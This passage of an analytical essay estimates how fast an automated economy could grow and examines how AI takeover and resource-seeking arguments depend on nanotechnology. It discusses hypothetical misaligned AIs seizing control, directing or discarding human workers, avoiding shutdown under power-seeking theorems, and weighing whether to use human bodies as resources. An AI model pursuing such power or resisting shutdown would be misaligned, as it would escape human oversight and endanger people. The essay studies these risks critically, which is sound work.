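The number of machines therefore grows by 85/150, or 0.57 a year. If new machines start work at once and are divided between the two industries in the same proportion, the economy keeps growing at that rate and doubles every ln 2 / 0.57 = 1.2 years. Any other division of the machines gives slower growth. With 75 in each industry, the steelworks would make 300 tonnes but the shop could use only 150, and the growth rate would be 0.40 a year.

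For any number of industries, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials used up, D the equipment that wears out and K the equipment an industry must hold. Von Neumann's growth rate is the value of g at which the equation holds with every industry producing something. The solution also gives the fastest-growing mix of industries.

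### What the American tables give

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this method to the United States in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). He also wrote the more technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the government's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and adds one industry that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

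He assumed that a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four people, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces about 130. The second figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at the present use of plants falls only from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the economy still doubles in about two years.

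The table shows annual growth rates as the series adds each complication. "Emergency" is the US Census Bureau's term for running plants day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

| | Present use of plants | Emergency | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
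| With delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With people consuming part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

After accounting for mining, fuel and delays, the emergency rate of 0.59 means the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If plants were used as they are today, doubling would take 1.5 years. The last row comes from a standard economic model of how much people save. An optimizer that didn't care what people consume would be closer to the row above it.

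Other industrial countries give similar results. In a coarser calculation with free labour, 15 of them had rates between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France), compared with 0.54 for the United States by the same method. (*The AI Industrial Explosion* sets aside much higher results for Britain and Ireland as faults in the data.)

The method has two weaknesses that these comparisons can't reveal. It treats each country as a closed economy, which assumes that the United States could make everything it imports using its own production methods. Even 398 industries are also broad categories, so the tables average a machine part that is hard to make in large numbers with parts that are easy to make.

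### Metals, oil and electricity

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect of poorer deposits by multiplying the equipment that mines and wells need for each unit of output. The starting growth rate is 0.79 a year, the emergency rate before the later deductions.

| Industry that needs more equipment | 5 times as much | 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.78 | 0.75 |
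| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even a large rise in its costs slows growth very little. By the series' estimate, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

Oil is a more serious problem. The world has used about half of its recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. The series estimates that doubling the present stock of equipment and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

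An economy that ran entirely on electricity could avoid the shortage but would grow more slowly. At the prices expected for 2030, it would grow at a rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. It would then double in 1.4 and 1.5 years respectively, before allowing for construction delays. Binder estimates that an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

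### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, but it would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent and basic metals from 0.6 to 7 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent. In the two-industry example, an economy that started with 75 machines in each industry would have to put all its new machines into the shop until the shop had twice as many as the steelworks.

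The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly a central planner could make this change while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Power and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. If plants run day and night and new equipment works immediately, utility output doubles after 2.4 years, again after another 1.4 years, and a third time after another 1.1. If new equipment takes half a year to start working and half of all output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

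One version of the model lets the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse what they contain. This bears on whether an AI would gain from taking things apart, and the gain is small. Even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value, utilities double at most a few months sooner. One reason is that people are using most of the equipment, and the planner, unlike an optimizer, has to maintain their consumption. Much of the surplus is also housing, which is of little use for building factories, and this would limit an optimizer too.

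A simpler calculation in the same part shows how much the size of the first investment matters. If investors put a fraction f of the economy's yearly output into fully automated industry, which then reinvests everything it makes, total output doubles after

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

years, where k is the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. Because f appears inside a logarithm, it has a weak effect. Investing 13 percent of output leads to a doubling in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent leads to one in about twelve. An AI that began with a small share of the economy would therefore lose years rather than decades, as long as it could buy from the rest of the economy whatever its own factories didn't yet make.

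### Energy and the fastest possible doubling

A power system can't reproduce faster than it can generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and growth can't exceed one tenth a day. Every industry has a similar payback time, which is how long it takes to produce as much of its own product as was used to build it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives payback times of 1.6 years for electricity, 29 days for machine tools and 19 days for iron and steel in an electrified economy with today's solar panels. Electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the economy as a whole grows at 0.48 a year.

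Better solar panels would therefore raise the limit considerably. Much of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades, which is wasteful if the number of panels doubles every few months. The series describes a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that would be rolled out over the ground and last a year. A system combining this film with iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After allowing for the factories that make the system and for supply chain delays, energy production could double in as little as 16 days, by the series' calculations.

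The 16-day limit applies to one industry and was calculated for a system that nobody has built. The solar cells are a type that has reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory but is not in large-scale production. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but in tests it has lasted for hundreds of hours. The series also warns that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than power does, so one of them might limit growth first. The calculation is good evidence that energy need not keep the doubling time near a year, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the economy could keep up.

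Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach similar conclusions about both ends of the range. They estimate that automated industry using present technology would double about once a year, and that nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. The speed matters to them partly because many of the ways an AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new factories and equipment.

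Nanotechnology would not remove the energy limit. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same limits on batteries and conductors, so their energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they used power where and when they collected it, the thickness of the solar film would set the limit, and the supply could double in several days. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. The physics of energy therefore allows the low end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, but only for an economy that hardly moves anything.

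### How fast robot production is growing

Robot production has been growing much more slowly than these models allow. Denain and Rivière (2026) collected figures for the research institute Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* and found that production doubles about every three years on average.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
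| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

These rates mostly reflect demand, so they are weak evidence of how many robots industry could make. The humanoid figure is also unreliable as a trend because production started close to zero and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

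Wars are a better guide to what happens when demand suddenly rises. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar shock could make production of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months. That is close to the rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but it applies to a single product. A country at war can make more planes by making fewer cars, but an economy can't double its output of everything by moving resources from one product to another.

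The same report also identifies precision reducers as a part that would run short. A reducer is a gear unit that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If all the world's precision reducers went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimates assume human engineers and workers throughout, and they expect robots that build robots to speed up production later.

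Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, fairly close to what several years at those rates would give. The two approaches therefore give roughly similar results for the start. They can't be compared after that, because Denain and Rivière stop at about the point where automated growth would begin.

Chip production is a more serious reason to doubt fast growth. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States estimates the effect of an AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Even if capable humanoid robots were available immediately, he expects chip output to grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year over the next two or three years instead of 7 percent, and output of advanced chips to grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent instead of 14. At 18 percent a year, output would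 take more than four years to double.

His forecast covers only the first few years, when Binder's model also shows slow growth in the industries that need the most equipment. But if the supply of advanced chips kept growing at that pace, it would eventually limit the number of artificial workers. How soon that happens depends on how many workers each chip can replace, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

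### Objections to the growth rates

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the workers can learn the remaining tasks, which is doubtful if the tasks belong to a few highly skilled trades. It also assumes that they are willing to do them. An AI acting against people's interests could not count on their help, so a single essential task that it could not automate might be enough to stop production.

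Construction time slows growth more when growth is fast, because an unfinished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. In the two-industry example, a half-year wait before each new machine starts work reduces the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.44. In the American model, if buildings took an extra two years to become useful and equipment took none, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, but the economy would still double in 1.4 years. The average wait between installing materials and using them is only about half the building time, because builders keep installing materials until just before a factory opens. Denain and Rivière found that new factories take 6 to 9 months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries, so the assumed six-month average wait for structures is within the range builders already achieve.

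Governments might forbid this kind of growth. Binder expects a ban to fail because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so some country would allow it. This argument is about politics, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. "Almost anywhere" seems too strong, since only a few places make advanced chips and their governments have already restricted exports. Rules in those places could delay other countries for years. The rules would probably do less to stop an AI that already controlled chip plants.

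Another objection is that nobody would buy so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present output. That is enough demand for output to double at least three times. The objection hardly applies to an optimizer, which would produce for its own goal and would not need customers.

The objection that limits the results most is that a maximum growth rate isn't a forecast. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, he wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He says economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. His results depend on AI being able to do all the work of production and on its owners reinvesting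 most of what they make. An optimizer would have its own reasons to reinvest, so the second condition is easier to meet in the argument about AI than in an economic forecast. But the tables can't show whether an AI could do all the work or gain control of the industry.

### From doublings to tonnes

Mines now dig up about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year. If an automated economy began with a capacity of m tonnes a year, the number of doublings it would need to reach M tonnes a year is

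N = log₂(M/m).

The table starts from the iron ore figure and compares a doubling time of 1.2 years with a more cautious two years. It leaves out the first few years, when the mix of industries would be changing.

| Mass processed in a single year | Doublings | Years at 1.2 per doubling | Years at 2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 billion tonnes, about the world's known iron ore | 8.3 | 10 | 17 |
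| 220 trillion tonnes, the top metre of all land | 16.4 | 20 | 33 |
| 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, the whole Earth | 41 | 49 | 82 |

Only the first row is realistic for an economy that runs on sunlight reaching the ground. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar film covering all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. That is about 330 times the 18 terawatts at which the series starts, or 8.4 doublings. Separating the top metre of land into its elements within a year would take at least 15 times as much power as the film would deliver, even at the thermodynamic minimum of about 13 megajoules per kilogram. To keep doubling, the optimizer would need another power source, such as fusion or solar collectors in space.

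How soon panels would cover the land depends mostly on the doubling time. At 1.2 years per doubling, it would take about ten years. If the whole economy could keep pace with the 16-day limit for energy, it would take about four and a half months. The panels would need surprisingly little material. The series lists about 164 billion tonnes of iron, 22 billion of carbon and 5 billion of copper. Ordinary mines could supply all of this in principle, although the copper would exceed known deposits.

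Growth at these rates would multiply what industry already does with ore, fuel and sunlight without widening the range of materials it can use. All human bodies together weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes, or roughly two months' output of today's iron ore mines. An automated economy could handle that mass from the start, but however many times it doubled, it would still need a process for turning bodies into something useful.

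## Which arguments about AI and resources need nanotechnology

An optimizer that could turn bodies into something useful would do so only if the product were worth the effort, and the same is true of ore, wood and rock. How much the resource argument relies on nanotechnology therefore depends partly on how much effort the conversion takes. It also depends on what the argument is meant to prove, because an AI could seek resources, or even take control from people, without dismantling the planet.

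### A rule for partial fungibility

If some matter is easier to use than other matter, an optimizer has reason to take a particular stock of it when

V > C + F + R.

V is the value, for the optimizer's goal, of what it can make from the stock, and C measures the resources it needs to convert the stock. F is the value of what it gives up, including other uses of the stock and other work its machines could do. R measures the resources it needs to overcome anyone who resists.

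Today's prices roughly indicate the labour, energy and equipment the optimizer would have to commit, even though it wouldn't value money itself. With conventional industry, it would use scrap steel first, because the iron in scrap is already free of oxygen. Melting a kilogram of scrap takes at least 1.3 megajoules, while separating a kilogram of iron from its oxide takes 6.6. It would use iron ore next, because ore needs more energy but is much more plentiful.

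Forests would probably come third, though an optimizer might clear them more for the land than for the wood. If forests held all of the world's 450 gigatonnes of plant carbon, burning the wood on an average square metre of forest would release about 400 megajoules. A solar panel covering the same area produces about 700 megajoules of electricity a year, even in a cloudy country.

Common rock is good for concrete and fill, but ore is a better source of metal. Human bodies would be the least worthwhile resource to use. Burning one in a power station could generate about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $5. Most rock is undefended, but overcoming almost any human resistance would cost more than the electricity is worth.

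Nanofactories would raise the value of carbon. Drexler expected feedstock to cost a dollar a kilogram. At that price, propane containing as much carbon as an adult's body would cost about $16. That is three times what the body is worth as fuel, but still very little.

| Stock | With conventional industry | With nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap steel | Taken first | Taken early, where carbon can't replace metal |
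| Iron ore | Taken in bulk | Taken in bulk, unless carbon replaces steel |
| Forest | Taken for land, fuel and timber | Taken for land and carbon, perhaps before ore |
| Common rock | Mostly left | Taken if separating its elements becomes cheap |
| Human bodies | Left | Left unless resistance costs almost nothing |

Nanotechnology changes the order little, except that wood might overtake steel. It could move the stopping point, the poorest stock still worth taking, a long way, from poor ore into ordinary rock. Ordinary industrial growth could also move the stopping point by lowering F, because an optimizer with spare machines gives up less by using one on a poor source.

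A free-floating replicator that lived on organic matter would also change the order, consuming forests and bodies before rock and leaving people little chance to resist. R could also fall to zero if people had already died from another cause. An optimizer might then use their bodies as a small extra source of fuel or carbon, but they would not have died because of the value of that material.

### What each argument requires

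Writers on AI risk draw three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that an AI would seek resources, that it would take control from people, and that it would dismantle everything. The earlier conclusions don't imply the later ones. A company, for example, can seek resources without governing a country. The table gives the lowest grade of fungibility that each main argument requires, from grade 1 (matter is usable in its present form) to grade 4 (any matter is as good as any other).

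| Argument | Conclusion about the AI | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro on the chess robot | Seeks resources | 1 |
| Bostrom on convergent means | Seeks resources | 1 |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems | Strips regions it doesn't care about | 2 |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking | Takes control | 1 |
| Karnofsky on defeating humanity | Takes control | 1 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book | Takes control and no longer needs people | 2 |
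| Bostrom on bodies as resources | Dismantles people | 3 |
| Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms | Dismantles people | 3 |

Omohundro's robot can get more computing power by copying itself onto existing computers, which are useful as they are. Arbital predicts that an AI would seek "matter, energy, and computation", and an AI could buy or steal energy and computation without converting any matter itself. Grade 2 is enough for ore and fuel. Bostrom's convergence thesis holds at any grade, since he lets the value of resources depend on the available technology. An AI would have reason to want some resources at any grade, and would want more at a higher one.

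Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares formalized the resource argument in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) explains their model in detail. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the AI decides what to do in each region and how many resources to spend there. Whatever a region yields goes back into a common pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a cheap lunch if it always recovers the resources spent in a region and sometimes yields more.

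They prove that an AI indifferent to a region will take resources from it if a cheap lunch there lets it do better elsewhere. An AI that does care about the region will still take them if

U(take) > U(leave) + c.

U(take) is the total value of the AI's plan with the cheap lunch, U(leave) is the value of its best plan that gains nothing from the region, and c is the largest difference that the region's own condition can make to the AI. This rule is close to the one for partial fungibility, with c as part of F. The model already includes C, because a lunch is cheap only if it returns what the AI spent. The model has no separate term for R, but determined resistance would reduce what the region yields.

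The theorems assume that the AI can use resources from any region in any other, which is true of electricity and fairly true of steel. They don't assume that everything in a region is a resource. An AI would leave a region of worthless rock alone because stripping it would yield no net resources, while grade 2 is enough to yield a net gain from a region with good ore. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an AI with no preferences about a region will strip it "whenever doing so yields net resources".

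Their illustration, the Bit Universe, assumes much more. Every region contains the same number of bits. The AI gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 in any region and can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 in any other. It gives the 1s in each region a fixed weight, so it gains by moving energy from the human region to any region with a greater weight. One usable bit is as good as another, as in grade 4, and moving the energy takes no energy.

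Adding a cost changes the result. If only a fraction e of the energy survived the move, the AI would gain only when

e × w > h.

An AI that valued bits elsewhere ten times as highly as those in the human region would leave that region alone if conversion lost more than 90 percent of the energy. An AI that didn't care about people at all (h = 0) would gain from any surviving energy, so it would be stopped only if conversion used more energy than it yielded. Large conversion losses therefore protect people much better against an AI that cares about them a little than against one that doesn't care at all.

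### Taking control without new technology

The best-known argument about control comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) by then, they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents that merely look attractive to use; (4) some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. None of these premises is about the use of matter. An agent could gain power over people through computers, money, weapons and institutions that already exist.

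*For FAI* made the same point against bringing nanotechnology into the discussion. Its author was convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing enemies. Adding molecular machines made the story more vivid but less probable, because two things had to be true instead of one. A commenter replied that nanotechnology was only one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, so the chance of at least one working was fairly high. This is a reasonable defence of using nanotechnology as an example, but it doesn't support a conclusion that depends on nanotechnology specifically.

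Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that enough AIs working together could win a conflict with people without being smarter than them. Running that many AIs would take many computers and a great deal of electricity, but no technology that might be physically impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that they expect a superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They deliberately gave the AI in the book's takeover scenario, which is in the second part, no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, whether by ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They think humanity would lose anyway. Their argument therefore doesn't assume nanotechnology, but this is not evidence that the scenario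 would work.

They still give nanotechnology a role, mostly as a source of speed and surprise. They suggest that an AI that developed it a few months before anyone else could destroy every competitor, human or artificial. In one of their examples, tiny machines spread through the air and poison nearly everyone at the same moment. The machines build themselves using sunlight and air, not atoms from the victims' bodies.

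An AI that got rid of people would have to run its own power stations and replace its own computers. That requires grade 2 and a workforce of robots, which is why the book is at grade 2 in the table. Carlsmith's argument requires less, because people could be powerless and still do the maintenance.

### Dismantling everything

Only the third conclusion needs grade 3. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated his point that an AI calculating pi might harm people either because they threaten it or because they are physical resources. If people threatened it, an AI could kill them with any weapon, regardless of what it could make from their bodies. Their value as resources gives it a reason to harm them only if it can use what bodies contain and V exceeds the other three terms. It is doubtful that V would exceed them for living people, even with nanofactories.

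If Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms covers ordinary rock as well as people, it also requires grade 3, and at low cost. Grade 2 is enough only for the weaker claim that an AI would take the land and sunlight people depend on.

Chemistry rules out grade 4, but none of the arguments depends on it outside a simplified illustration like the Bit Universe.

### Would an AI want the resources at all?

All of this assumes that an AI would try to acquire any resource it found useful. Two philosophers have questioned that assumption, and their objections would apply even if matter were perfectly interchangeable. A third philosopher has partly defended the assumption.

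Bostrom joins the claim that having resources would help an AI reach its goal with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI sent to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and repurpose anyone's atoms, since that would only delay the milk.

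Gallow then asks what can be predicted about an AI if nothing is known about its desires. He treats them as a random draw in which every possible way the world could turn out is equally likely to please it. Between any two options, the AI is then as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is to gather more resources. With three or more options a bias does appear. If an option A leads to each outcome W with probability P(W), the uncertainty about how much the AI will like A is proportional to

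√(Σ P(W)²),

as long as the desires follow a bell curve. The quantity is 1 if A has a certain outcome and 0.1 if A has 100 equally likely outcomes. A larger value makes A more likely to be the AI's favourite, and also more likely to be its least favourite. The AI is therefore somewhat biased towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

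The result depends heavily on what counts as a way the world could turn out. Gallow includes the AI's own choice, so an AI calculating pi may prefer not to take time off to rearrange humanity's atoms. If it cares only about how many digits it has at the end, extra computers are worth the interruption whenever they save more time than they take to build. The optimizer in this dispute is usually of the second kind. Gallow is right that proponents have to argue that an AI would be like this, because random desires don't imply it.

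Gallow's numbers are also less reassuring than his conclusion. He shows that with n options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one the AI chooses. If one of four options is to disempower humanity, the AI has at least a 12.5 percent chance of choosing it. That isn't enough to call catastrophe the default outcome, which is the claim he set out to test, but few people would accept such a risk. The figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on how finely the options are divided and on the assumption that the AI's desires are random, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument.

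### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad. He also starts from an unknown goal, but he attaches the AI's preferences to final outcomes and allows different choices to lead to the same outcome. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to those outcomes. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

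Money, energy and computing power come closest to expanding every kind of option an agent has, and Tarsney takes this as some support for the claim about resources. He adds that treating them as useful for any end "involves quite a bit of idealization". One reason is that resources are only partly interchangeable. Spare iron increases what an agent can do with iron and leaves much else unchanged, so it fits Tarsney's weaker result at best. If digging up the iron takes time or machines that the agent could have used for something else, even the weaker result may not apply, because digging and not digging would each allow something the other doesn't.

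Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every case. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to a quarter, leaving the others at a twelfth each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied by nine of the ten | 100% chance of satisfaction | 92% |
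| Agent satisfied by only one | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the power to rule something out over the power to favour something, and the agent that is hard to please has the opposite preference. Nobody could predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goal.

Tarsney's model predicts power-seeking more reliably when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in the model would want that power unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. The model predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals. Nanotechnology could therefore matter for a reason largely unrelated to raw materials, because if it gave one AI an overwhelming lead, that AI would be in the kind of situation where the case for power-seeking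 is strongest.

Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, each of several friends has complete control over the pizza toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. But one use of matter can rule out another, since a field covered with solar panels can't also grow wheat. If an AI and humanity wanted the same land, they would be in conflict over it however fungible matter is. They might still share it if the AI would lose more by fighting than the land was worth.

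### Thorstad's demand for a stronger premise

Thorstad accepts that resources help with many goals, but he says the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise. This premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents would pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

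Thorstad finds Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about an indifferent AI plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning. He points out that someone has to choose the weight the AI gives to the human region. If its designers made that weight large, the same theorem would predict that resources flow towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect even an AI that cared about the region to rearrange it in ways its inhabitants wouldn't like, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad answers that this may be true but doesn't follow from the theorems.

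Thorstad is also unconvinced by a later theorem from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). It shows that if the rewards assigned to different situations are shuffled among them, most shuffles favour choices that keep more options open. Being switched off leaves no options, so most agents with shuffled rewards avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most of these agents would go there. Either people could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent wants. Thorstad leans towards the second, and the objection seems right. It weakens the theorem but does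 little to the older argument, which never relied on counting options.

The main disagreement is about how badly an AI's goals are likely to go wrong. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would technically be misaligned but would threaten nobody. Thorstad thinks advanced systems will understand human values too well to make the extreme mistakes that the argument requires. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible reasons.

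The model's answer is weak evidence about how an agent would behave with real power, because it shows only that the model can produce the right objection when someone raises the issue, not that it would act on that objection. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so. But he is right that the burden of proof is on those who predict catastrophe. They can't meet it with a theory of manufacturing, because even a universal disassembler would be harmless if the AI controlling it didn't want to use it on people.

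### Would reliance on industry protect people?

If an AI did have such a goal, being limited to conventional industry might still make it less dangerous, because it would need human workers for longer. *The Industrial Explosion*, which its authors call a rough research note, supports the claim that an AI would need human workers. It forecasts that growth will begin with people doing physical work under an AI's direction, because millions of copies of an AI could start work soon after its training, while building millions of capable robots would take years.

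The robot figures from Binder's model give a rough idea of how long replacing human workers would take. After about four years there would be 20 million robots, each doing the work of four people. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so the number of robots would have to double five or six more times to replace them all. At one to two years per doubling, the total, including the first four years, is ten to fifteen years. An optimizer might need only a tenth of today's workforce, since it wouldn't need restaurants or schools. In that case, it could do without people after six to eight years.

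During those years, the AI would need human workers, so killing everyone would defeat its own purpose. But it would have no such reason to protect people whose work it didn't need, and needing workers wouldn't stop it from controlling them. *The Industrial Explosion* describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI gives each one instructions in real time. It estimates that better direction, better-run firms and more manual workers could together raise physical output about tenfold. An AI could therefore acquire a great deal of industrial power before it had many robots. The workers could still strike or sabotage their machines if they knew what they were helping to build.

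A related objection is that slow conversion leaves time to respond. Conventional industry is easier to notice than microscopic machines. If an automated economy got all its power from solar film and doubled every 1.2 years, the film would cover a tenth of the world's land (about as much as farmers now use for crops) after roughly six years, and the rest about four years later. People would have several years of visible warning, compared with weeks or months in the replicator scenarios.

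However, they might not treat it as a warning. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts strong incentives to let the growth continue, because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and rival states would compete for the military technology it made possible. For much of that time, an AI pursuing a harmful goal could look the same as one making everybody rich. The note also predicts that AI's thinking will improve sooner and faster than its factories, so people might face a far more capable opponent long before it had much industry of its own.

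The delay is most useful if an AI has to build up industry before it can take control. Governments could then inspect factories, limit the supply of chips or shut off power while they still could. An AI that took control first, by the methods described in *For FAI*, could convert matter as slowly as it liked.
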